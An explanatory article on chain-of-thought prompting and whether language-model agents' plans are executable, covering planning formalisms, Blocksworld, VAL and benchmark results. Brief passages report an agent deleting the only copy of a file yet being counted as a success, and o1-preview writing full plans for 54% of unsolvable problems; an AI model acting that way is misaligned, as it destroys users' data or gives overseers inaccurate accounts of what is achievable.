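# Chain-of-thought reasoning and the constraints on an agent's actions

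## What chain-of-thought prompting is, and what makes an action executable

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2022 for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic puzzles, where the output is a number or a word and a wrong answer does no harm outside the test. Developers have since put language models in charge of tools, servers and robots. There the output is an action, which can be executed only if certain conditions hold, however well the model writes. For example, a robot arm cannot lift a block that has another block on top of it, and a full server cannot take more traffic. A model can split a task into sensible parts and still choose an action that fails one of these conditions. Studying how often this happens, and why, requires precise terms, most of which come from automated planning,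 a branch of AI much older than language models.

### Three ways to get written reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used "chain of thought" to mean the natural-language steps a model writes before its final output. They preferred the term to "explanation" because explanations usually come after the answer. Another common word for this text is "trace".

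Their method is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples (exemplars) before the real question. In one exemplar, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary exemplar gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version also shows the working, that two cans of three make six and five plus six is eleven. The real question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the answer-only exemplar. After the exemplar with working, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and answered 9. Nobody retrained the model. The same eight handwritten exemplars were used for four of the five arithmetic benchmarks, and the largest models became much more accurate.

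Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the exemplars and added one sentence to the question, "Let's think step by step". This zero-shot version calls the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to get the answer. The second prompt contains the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the reply ends in something a program can parse. The program still had to clean up some replies, and from "probably 375 and 376" it kept 375. A wrong extraction loses at most a point on a benchmark, but an agent's output goes through a similar parser, and whatever the parser extracts is carried out as an action.

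Reasoning-trained models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, need neither exemplars nor an instruction to think step by step, because their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to reason at length without being prompted. Their traces can be very long. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments) on a single planning task, though it also solved more tasks than the best conventional planning program they tried. Much of the research on prompting leaves such models out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, deliberately excluded them because training for long reasoning already provides part of what a prompting strategy would add. GPT-4o's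 failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would fail.

### From an answer to an action

One exemplar by Wei and colleagues is for a robot whose user asks for something that isn't a fruit. In the chain of thought, the robot chooses an energy bar, and the output is a plan: find the energy bar, pick it up, find the user, put it down, done. The reasoning is sound, but the plan works only if there is an energy bar to find, and the exemplar doesn't include that information.

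An agent can at least look. It is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, receives an observation and chooses again. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the agent's context at step t as

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

the full history of observations o and actions a, and the model picks the next action from that history. ReAct makes one change to this loop. Besides the actions that the environment offers, the model may also produce any piece of language, which Yao and colleagues call a thought. A thought has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. The system adds it to the context, where it can influence later choices.

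In the resulting format, thoughts, actions and observations alternate. For questions that need Wikipedia, the model has three actions: search[entity], lookup[string] and finish[answer]. A thought might be a plan to look up one fact and then a second. The model then searches, and the observation is the first five sentences of the page, or a list of similar titles if no such page exists. On household tasks in a text game, which take many more actions, the model decides when to insert a thought. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one. Thoughts helped on tasks like this, but a thought only adds text to the context, and nothing in the format checks whether the next action is possible.

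### States, actions and plans

Automated planning has a definition of "possible". A planning task consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function γ, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. The transition function takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It is partial, meaning that for some pairs it returns nothing. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues build the other definitions on that gap:

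- An action a is applicable in state s if γ(s, a) is defined.
- A plan is executable if every action in it is applicable when its turn comes.
- A plan is valid if it is executable and ends in a goal state.

What leaves γ undefined is a missing precondition, a fact that must hold in the current state for the action to be possible. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, treat a state as a set of facts and give each action three more sets: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). The action is applicable when pre(a) ⊆ s. The next state is then

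t = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

and every fact that the action doesn't mention stays as it was. Working out what is true now, by applying this rule from the starting state through everything that has happened since, is called state tracking.

Planning researchers write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues designed it for a planning competition (*PDDL*, 1998). A domain file lists the kinds of fact and the actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. A problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The designers wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out advice on how to solve problems in it.

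A verifier is a program that checks a plan or action against an explicit model of this sort. The standard verifier for PDDL is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox first built for the 3rd International Planning Competition, where several thousand plans had to be checked (*VAL*, 2004). VAL reads the domain, the problem and the plan, and rejects anything that doesn't parse. It then simulates the plan, testing each action's preconditions against the current state and updating the state after each action, and finally tests the goal. When a precondition fails, VAL also lists changes to the state that would satisfy it, though these can be odd. In an example on the tool's web page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, Bob can review a book if he has it open or if it isn't worth reading. He has the book, but it is closed, so VAL lists two possible changes, which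 are opening the book and making it not worth reading.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still uses VAL to grade language models' plans of up to 42 actions. VAL checks a plan exactly, but only against the files it is given, so if the domain file omits a condition, VAL will pass a plan that violates it.

### A worked example

Blocksworld, the domain in that 2026 test and in a great many others, has a table, some blocks and one arm that holds at most one block. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the arm isn't holding it. There are four actions:

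- Pick up X: X is clear, X is on the table, and the arm is empty.
- Put down X: the arm is holding X.
- Stack X on Y: the arm is holding X, and Y is clear.
- Unstack X from Y: X is on Y, X is clear, and the arm is empty.

Suppose that block B sits on block A, A is on the table, C is on the table with nothing on it, and the arm is empty. The goal is to have A on C. The plan "pick up A, stack A on C" fails at its first step, even though it names the right block and destination in a sensible order. The arm can pick up A only if A is on the table, A is clear (nothing is on it), and the arm is empty. A isn't clear because B is on it, so the arm can't pick it up, and the plan never reaches a state in which the stacking could be tried.

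This four-step plan is valid:

| Action | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack B from A | B on A; B clear; arm empty | Arm holds B; A and C on the table, both clear |
| Put down B | Arm holds B | A, B and C on the table, all clear; arm empty |
| Pick up A | A clear; A on the table; arm empty | Arm holds A; B and C on the table, both clear |
| Stack A on C | Arm holds A; C clear | A on C; B and C on the table; A and B clear; arm empty |

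Changing the second step shows why state tracking matters. If the arm stacks B on C instead of putting it on the table, the next action, picking up A, is still applicable, but the plan fails at step four because B now covers C. C was clear at the start, so a model that checks the last action against the initial state will miss the problem. The two-step plan "unstack B from A, put down B" is executable but not valid, because A never reaches C.

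A valid plan can include unnecessary steps. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) prints a six-step GPT-4 plan for a problem that needs only four. The model unnecessarily moved a red block off a blue one, and the plan still counted as a success. The prompt also states the Blocksworld rules in plain English, including the rule that a block must be clear before the arm picks it up. A model that tries to pick up a covered block in this test has therefore been given the rule it breaks. Suppose block B is on block A and the model issues "pick up A". It may have lost track of where B is, or it may have correctly written that B is on A and issued the action anyway. Only the second case is a knowing-doing gap, a difference between what a model states correctly and what it then does. VAL's report is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them also requires reading the model's reasoning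 trace.

### Planning first or acting step by step

In offline planning, the model writes the whole plan before acting. In online planning, the agent acts and observes one step at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues show GPT-4o doing the same task both ways. Two servers share some traffic, and the goal is to move all of it to the first server and switch off the second. Offline, GPT-4o wrote four actions: detach a batch of traffic from the second server, attach it to the first, attach a waiting batch to the first, and power off the second. Online, in the ReAct format, it made eight calls. Three fetched the task, the list of actions and the current state, four were actions, and the last marked the task as finished. Both runs succeeded.

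Failures in the two settings need careful counting, because a violation rate can be the share of attempted actions that break a constraint or the share of episodes (whole runs at a task) that contain such an action. If each of an agent's actions has a 5% chance of breaking a constraint, independently of the others, its violation rate is 5% per action but 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, per ten-action episode. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues count episodes, and in their online environment a single inapplicable action ends the episode.

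### Four kinds of execution constraint

An execution constraint is any condition an action must meet before the environment can carry it out or the people in charge will permit it. These conditions include more than Blocksworld-style preconditions. Sorting them into four kinds is useful because environments differ in which ones they enforce automatically.

To fit the interface format, an action has to name a real tool and real objects, with the right number of arguments. If an agent in the server task tries to assign batch b4 and no such batch exists, the environment returns an error and nothing changes. Almost any software interface will reject such a call, since it has nothing to execute. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues treat these errors as failures of communication, and the agent may try again.

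An action may have a **physical or logical precondition**. For example, block A must be clear before an arm can pick it up. If block B is on top of A, a simulator rejects the action, but a real arm might close on A anyway and knock B over, so a failed action can do damage. Some environments give no sign that an action has failed. The 1998 PDDL manual by Ghallab and colleagues includes an action for putting an object into a briefcase. If the object and the briefcase are in different places, the action still goes ahead but has no effect, and an agent that doesn't check the result will carry on as if it had packed the object.

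**Resource or ordering limit.** Each server in the task above has room for three batches, and an agent can power a server off only once its load is zero, so it must move the traffic first. The environment tracks capacity and load, and rejects any action that breaks either limit. A limit on the whole run is harder to anticipate. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues allow the agent max(20, 3L\*) calls on a solvable task, where L\* is the length of the shortest valid plan, but don't tell it the limit. The limit for the four-step server task is 20 calls. The environment accepts each call individually, but an agent that uses all 20 without declaring an end fails.

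**Rule or policy.** Some hospital patients need an isolation bed, even though an ordinary bed could physically hold them. In the hospital domain of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the simulator blocks the admission of such a patient to an ordinary bed only because they coded the rule as a precondition. The 1998 version of PDDL handled rules of this type separately, as safety constraints. Its example is a software agent that must not delete files without a tape backup. Deleting a file that has no backup is still an applicable action, and a plan may even break a safety constraint partway through, provided that the constraint holds again at the end.

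Environments mostly reject badly formatted and impossible actions, enforce the limits they track, and allow rule violations unless someone has written the rule into code. One way to do that is a guard, a program that sits between the agent and the environment, checks each action as it arrives, and blocks any that break a coded rule. A verifier like VAL can instead check a finished plan before it runs. Without either, an agent can delete the only copy of a file, reach its goal and be counted as a success, with no error message in the log.

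## How written reasoning breaks a problem into steps

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a model writes "Anna has 7 apples" on the way to an answer, it can read the 7 in later steps instead of working it out again. Chain-of-thought prompting and the much longer traces of reasoning-trained models both depend on this loop.

### Why writing the steps down helps

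Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The layers do a great deal in parallel. But when every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, a fixed number of layers leaves room for only so many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far intermediate tokens loosen this limit. They treat the model as a function f that takes a string x and returns one more token. Running it repeatedly gives

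f⁰(x) = x,  f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x)),

where the dot means that the new token goes on the end of the string. Each token can then carry a result forward to the next pass.

The benefit of written steps depends on how their number grows with the input length n. A transformer that answers immediately can't simulate every finite-state machine, a device that reads a list of symbols and may change state at each one. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, little changes, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help. If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. If it grows polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limits rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The positive results apply to an idealised transformer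 with slightly altered internals, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

Tracking the state of Blocksworld through a plan amounts to running a finite-state machine, because a fixed set of blocks has finitely many states and each action moves the world from one state to another. An agent that writes down the state after every action makes one small update at a time, while an agent that reads forty actions and must immediately name the block on top has to fit all the updates into a single pass or find a shortcut.

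Probability gives another view of the same benefit. Let x be the question, z = (z₁, …, z_T) the trace and a the answer. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, write the probability of an output as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on what came before. Splitting the output into trace and answer gives

p(z, a | x) = [∏ₜ p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, z_{t−1})] · p(a | x, z),

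and summing over every possible trace gives the probability of the answer:

p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z).

In the cafeteria problem, a model that answers without writing any steps has to predict 9 from the question alone. After writing "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9", it mostly just has to copy the answer, so p(a | x, z) is close to 1. Each factor in the product is also an easier prediction than the whole. But if the trace contains a mistake, the model conditions everything after it on that mistake, and a wrong answer becomes likely.

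A model normally writes one reasoning trace, but many different traces can lead to the same answer. A method called self-consistency samples several traces and takes the most common answer, as a rough estimate of which answer has the highest total probability across all possible traces.

### The 2022 experiment

The best-known result of Wei and colleagues is on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. These are some of the accuracies with the answer-only and worked versions of their eight exemplars (B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of model size):

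| Model | Answers only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense, and they scored lower than they did without them. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method needs a model of around 100 billion parameters. That threshold is now out of date, because the necessary size keeps falling as developers fine-tune models for chain of thought, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The gain also depended on the problem. On one-step problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought.

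Wei and colleagues used three variants to test what the written steps contribute. LaMDA 137B scored 5.4% when it wrote only an equation before the answer, 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation instead, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. None of these beat its 6.5% with no reasoning at all. The dots give the model extra tokens to process, but they are always the same, so they can't carry a result from one step to the next. Their failure to help fits the serial-computation explanation, in which the benefit comes from the content of the tokens.

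A model can reach the right answer through faulty written reasoning. In one problem, 36 penguins were sunbathing, then a third went swimming and another third went into a cave. LaMDA calculated that 12 went into the cave and gave 12 as the number still sunbathing. It never did the subtraction, but 12 happened to be correct. Wei and colleagues found that such coincidences were rare on GSM8K but much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

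The method also helped with robot instructions, the source of the energy-bar exemplar, raising PaLM 540B's score from 80.8% to 91.7% on a set of only 120 instructions. So written steps can improve plans of action as well as arithmetic, at least when the plans are short.

### Asking for the decomposition first

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model decides what to work out and works it out at the same time. Suppose Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. An ordinary chain goes straight to the calculation "Anna has 2 + 5 = 7" and then adds 5 and 7 to get 12. Two later methods separate deciding what to work out from doing the calculation.

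*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model first lists a problem's subproblems and then solves them in order. For example, the subproblems might be "How many apples does Anna have?" and "How many apples do they have together?" In the full version, each subproblem is a separate call to the model, and the prompt contains the earlier questions and their answers. When the model reaches the second question, "Anna has 7 apples" is already part of the input. Examples in the prompt show the model how to do both stages.

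Plan-and-solve prompting needs no exemplars. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction that begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and then asks the model to carry the plan out. For the apples, a model might write "Plan: find Anna's apples, then add Elsa's", followed by the two sums, all in one reply. The instruction is meant to keep the model from skipping steps. Wang and colleagues had checked 100 GSM8K answers that GPT-3 gave after the original phrase and found 46 wrong, of which 12 had a skipped step, 7 had calculation errors and 27 misunderstood the problem.

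The benefit of least-to-most prompting is clearest on long, regular tasks. Zhou and colleagues asked OpenAI's code-davinci-002 to join the last letters of a list of words, after showing it examples with two and three words. With least-to-most prompting, the model extends an earlier result. It has already found that "think, machine" gives "ke", so it adds the "g" from "learning" to get "keg". With chain-of-thought prompting, it starts again from the first word. On lists of four words, accuracy was 94.0% for least-to-most and 84.2% for chain of thought. On lists of twelve, it was 74.0% and 31.8%. Most of the least-to-most errors were mistakes in joining letters, such as adding "w" to "dte" and getting "dte".

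Least-to-most prompting solved about 62% of GSM8K problems, against 61% for chain-of-thought prompting. It did slightly worse on two-step problems but better on those with five or more steps, solving 45.2% against 39.1%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every problem it had failed when a person supplied the decomposition, so the hard part of these problems was finding the right subproblems. They also found that a decomposition prompt for maths doesn't transfer to common-sense questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

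Plan-and-solve prompting also had a modest effect. It raised GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.4% to 58.2%, or to 59.3% with further instructions to extract the variables and calculate intermediate results. Sampling ten traces with the longer prompt and taking the majority answer helped far more, raising accuracy to 73.7%. Majority voting can be used here because the answers are numbers, so different traces can agree on one.

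### Where the gains are

Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering from 110 papers. Chain of thought improved results by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, it raised accuracy from 56.1% to 56.8%. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam of general and academic knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from items in which the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

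Sprague and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the work chain of thought improves. A model first wrote a formal plan for each problem, such as a Python program for a maths question. It then answered straight from the plan, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a program that executed it. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on many datasets. Working through the plan in writing gave most of the improvement, and executing it with a program usually did better. They therefore call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver.

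I don't think this really conflicts with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that a correct decomposition is nearly enough. In their tests the model still solved each subproblem in writing, so it had both the plan and the working.

### What the prompt still adds

Telling a model to think step by step helps less if the model was trained to reason. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that the instruction gave such models only marginal benefits and increased their response time by 20–80%. Other models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable.

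A chain-of-thought prompt can add little to a model's accuracy even when written reasoning adds a lot, because the model may write out its reasoning without being told to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, separated the two effects by getting direct answers in two ways. In one condition they asked the model for the final answer alone. In the other they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for working. The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition maths problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced answers. The gains differ because Qwen4-Max wrote a long reply to 79% of the problems even when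 asked for only the answer.

Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct answering, and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its "direct" answers. Some reported gains from chain-of-thought are therefore probably too small. The 2022 result is less affected because answer-only exemplars largely prevent this reasoning. Five of them cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. The comparison is getting harder to make for the newest models, because three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models.

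More steps aren't always better. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, added pointless steps to correct GSM8K traces, for instance by splitting one step into several trivial ones. Programs that score reasoning steps mostly didn't flag the additions, because each step was true. Lee and Yu also compressed traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 31–53% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

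### Teaching a procedure in Blocksworld

If worked examples teach a model a procedure, the model should be able to apply it to larger problems of the same kind. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this in Blocksworld with GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote five chain-of-thought prompts, listed here from the most general to the most specific:

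- "Let's think step by step", with no examples.
- A progression proof, which would suit any PDDL domain. For every action, the examples give the current state, the preconditions that make the action applicable, and the resulting state.
- A universal Blocksworld algorithm: put every block on the table, then build the stacks that the goal requires.
- A stacking prompt for problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack.
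- A lexicographic version of the stacking prompt, for goals in alphabetical order only (A, AB, ABC and so on).

They first tested each prompt on the range of problems it was meant for, and then compared prompts on 261 of the single-stack problems. These are about as easy as planning gets. The model has to find the bottom block in the goal and stack the others on it in order, so a stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions. The examples covered stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems went from three to twenty. VAL checked the plans. The shares of valid plans on the 261 problems were:

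| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or reasoning | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Progression proof | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Universal algorithm | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Stacking prompt | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

Accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Even the narrow prompts worked reliably only for a handful of blocks, although the procedure is the same for twenty blocks as for three. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't learned a general algorithm from the examples. They attributed the gains to pattern matching between the examples and the problem, which means someone has to write a new prompt for each narrow class of problem.

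The decline with stack height supports this better than the table does. The paper says that only the most specific prompt kept anything near the full gain, but the universal algorithm raised GPT-4's score to 51.3%, and Claude did better with it than with the stacking prompt. So a moderately general procedure did help, but only on problems up to a certain size.

For agents, the progression proof result is the most worrying in the table. The prompt's examples show how to check each action's preconditions, as an executable plan requires, but the models still produced few valid plans. Claude did worse with these examples than with none. Sampling several traces did not help either. Stechly and colleagues generated five plans per problem to choose the most frequent, but for most problems all five plans were different.

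They found similar declines on letter joining and on arithmetic with nested brackets, but not on tracking a coin through a series of flips, where GPT-4-Turbo stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. Wei and colleagues had also seen accuracy fall on longer inputs, but they interpreted their results more favourably. After exemplars with two words, PaLM 540B correctly joined the last letters of three words 94.8% of the time and of four words 63.0% of the time. Wei and colleagues counted this as generalisation because the model failed completely without chain of thought.

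One explanation for such a curve is that small errors accumulate. Stechly and colleagues rejected this explanation for arithmetic because the models they checked solved all 118 possible single-digit sums correctly. But those sums were isolated, and in a long expression the model must also find the innermost bracket and copy the rest correctly. Errors in those steps could still accumulate.

The main reply to *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* is that later models generalise further. None of the three models it tested on planning was trained for reasoning. In a later comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than the best conventional planner. This result contradicts any claim that language models can't plan at length. The paper's narrower finding about prompts still holds, because the improvement came mainly from training, and a few worked examples in a prompt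 teach a procedure much less effectively.

### Subgoals that block one another

In most of the tasks on which decomposition does well, every step is always possible. For example, a model can always add 2 to 5. Zhou and colleagues also tested least-to-most prompting on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. The method raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on the longer commands from 16.2% to 99.7%. The output looks like a plan, but the model never has to check whether an action can be carried out, because JUMP and LOOK have no preconditions.

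In Blocksworld, the subgoals of a problem can interfere with each other. Suppose that C is on A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The natural decomposition has two subgoals, each easy to reach on its own. If the agent puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, A is under both blocks, and the agent has to take B off C to reach it. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly. To avoid undoing a subgoal, the agent has to start on one, switch to the other, and then return to the first. It moves C to the table, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

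A model could list both subgoals in either order, and every line would be sensible. To discover the problem, it has to work out which blocks are clear after each action, and a list of subgoals doesn't contain that information.

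## A plausible plan and an executable plan

The Sussman anomaly is one case in which a sensible decomposition leads to trouble. A more general argument predicts such cases from the way language models produce text. It holds that the quality of a model's written reasoning is only weakly aligned with whether its actions are executable. ("Aligned" here just means that the two match, and has nothing to do with a model's values.) The argument goes:

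1. A model generates its trace as likely text.
2. Nothing in the generation checks preconditions.
3. One inapplicable action can void a whole plan.
4. So good prose does not guarantee an executable plan.

### Testing the premises

The claim about likely text fits GPT-3 well. Its developers trained it to predict the next token in text that people had written, so "open the fridge" is a likely step in a plan for getting milk because people often include it in such plans. The claim fits reasoning-trained models less well. Reinforcement learning makes a trace more likely if it led to a correct answer, so these models favor a step partly because it has worked before. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, an early model of this kind. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) guessed in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that the process resembled the training of the Go program AlphaGo,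 with pieces of reasoning in place of moves. Even so, a reasoning-trained model samples each token from a probability distribution, and a step that has usually worked can be wrong in the current state.

The main objection to the claim that nothing checks preconditions is that the model can write the check in its own trace, for instance "B is on A, so A isn't clear, so I have to move B first". It can do this even though the software that runs it has no component like VAL. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with enough written steps can, in principle, simulate the state changes that such a check depends on.

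But a written check is also generated text, so the model can get it wrong or leave it out, whereas VAL applies the same test to every action. When Stechly and colleagues put worked examples of precondition checks into the prompt, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus still produced few valid plans. The objection therefore shows that a model can check its actions, but not how reliably any given model does so.

The claim that one inapplicable action can void a plan is strictly true of a plan written offline and graded by VAL, but in practice the harm varies. An agent acting online may get an error message and try something else, and trying to open a door that is already open usually does no harm. An applicable action can be worse. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, the rules let the player push a box into a corner, but the player can never get it out again. The goal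 may then be out of reach even if every later action is applicable.

The conclusion is only that a well-written plan isn't guaranteed to be valid, which would be true even if 99% of a model's plans were valid. Claiming that well-written plans usually fail would require an error rate, and the argument doesn't include one.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that each step of a plan succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n steps succeed is

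p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a 50-step plan succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, when p is 0.99. When p is 0.95, a 20-step plan succeeds with probability of about 0.36. To have an even chance of completing n steps, a model needs p = 0.5^(1/n). For a 200-step plan, that allows about one error in every 290 steps.

The same formula shows how much an imperfect written check helps. If a model picks an applicable action 95% of the time, and its check catches and repairs four out of five inapplicable ones without rejecting any applicable ones, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. Over 50 steps, its chance of success rises from about 8% to 61%.

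Independence is only an approximation. Some tasks are easier than others, and errors that cluster in the hard ones spoil fewer plans than errors spread evenly. If p is 1 on half of all tasks and 0.98 on the other half, the average is still 0.99, but (1 + 0.98⁵⁰)/2, or about 0.68, of 50-step plans succeed instead of 0.61. Repetition also helps, because a model that gets a routine right once will probably get it right the next forty times. But one mistaken belief about the state can cause several later errors, and p may fall as a problem gets bigger.

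The results for o1-preview suggest that p does fall. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 600 Blocksworld problems whose solutions take 2 to 16 steps, and it solved 97.8%. If every problem had needed only two steps, p would be √0.978, or about 0.989, and longer plans would imply a higher p. If p were constant, o1-preview would therefore succeed on at least 64% of 40-step plans. On 110 larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, it solved only 23.6%, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. Unless its plans were far longer than necessary, it was making more errors per step on the larger problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes something similar in software agents. Their performance declines faster and faster as a conversation grows, and they start to reread files and repeat failed tool calls.

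### Household plans in 2022

An early experiment measured plausibility and executability separately. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked models for plans to carry out 88 household tasks, such as "make breakfast". They ran the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions. A plan counted as executable if the simulator could parse every step and every step's preconditions held. Ten people judged correctness, meaning whether the steps would complete the task. The models wrote the plans without writing out any reasoning first.

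GPT-3's plans seemed correct more often than plans written by people, but the simulator could run fewer than one in twelve of them. Huang and colleagues explained that the wording might not fit the simulator's format, as in "I first walk to the bedroom", or might be ambiguous, as in "open TV" for switching it on. Other steps, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", had no matching action or object in the simulator.

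They then had a second language model compare each step with all 47,522 steps the simulator allows and substitute the one closest in meaning. They gave the planning model the substituted step before it wrote the next one. They also chose a more relevant example for each prompt.

| Author of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 39.4% | 29.3% |
| Codex 12B | 18.1% | 64.9% |
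| GPT-3 175B | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| Codex 12B, steps mapped | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, steps mapped | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

Mapping made far more plans executable, but people judged fewer of them correct. The second model struggled with compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and some plans stopped early because VirtualHome had no suitable action. GPT-2's relatively high executability is misleading because it often just repeated the example plan from the prompt, which was executable but did a different task.

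GPT-3's low score of 7.8% is therefore due in large part to vocabulary. Leaving out the mapping cut GPT-3's final figure from 73.1% to 36.0%, even though the mapping never tested a precondition. Length doesn't explain the original failures, because GPT-3's plans and the human ones both averaged 9.7 steps. The models also had no information about the state of the home, so they couldn't have checked whether the fridge was already open. The experiment provides good evidence that plausible and executable plans differ, but little evidence about whether a model can reason about preconditions it has been told.

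### Blocksworld with the names changed

In Blocksworld, the prompt states all the rules, so a failure is harder to blame on missing information. But Blocksworld is also a famous puzzle with meaningful names, so a model might avoid picking up a covered block because people don't write about doing that, without applying the rule. PlanBench, the benchmark by Valmeekam and colleagues, tests for this with a version called Mystery Blocksworld. It replaces the names of the facts and actions with misleading words but keeps the rules the same, so the change doesn't affect a conventional planner.

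GPT-3 solved none of 600 renamed problems and its instruction-trained version solved 7, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). By 2024, the best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no such model reached 5% on the renamed ones. Without a worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 54.8% of the ordinary problems and none of the renamed ones. These results support the premise about likely text, since the models were evidently relying on what the words meant.

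Reasoning training changed this. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 52.8% of the Mystery problems, and 37.3% when the names were random strings. Both scores were still far below its 97.8% on ordinary Blocksworld. They also made 100 ordinary problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model correctly declared 27% of these unsolvable, wrote a full plan anyway for 54%, and gave an empty plan with no explanation for the rest.

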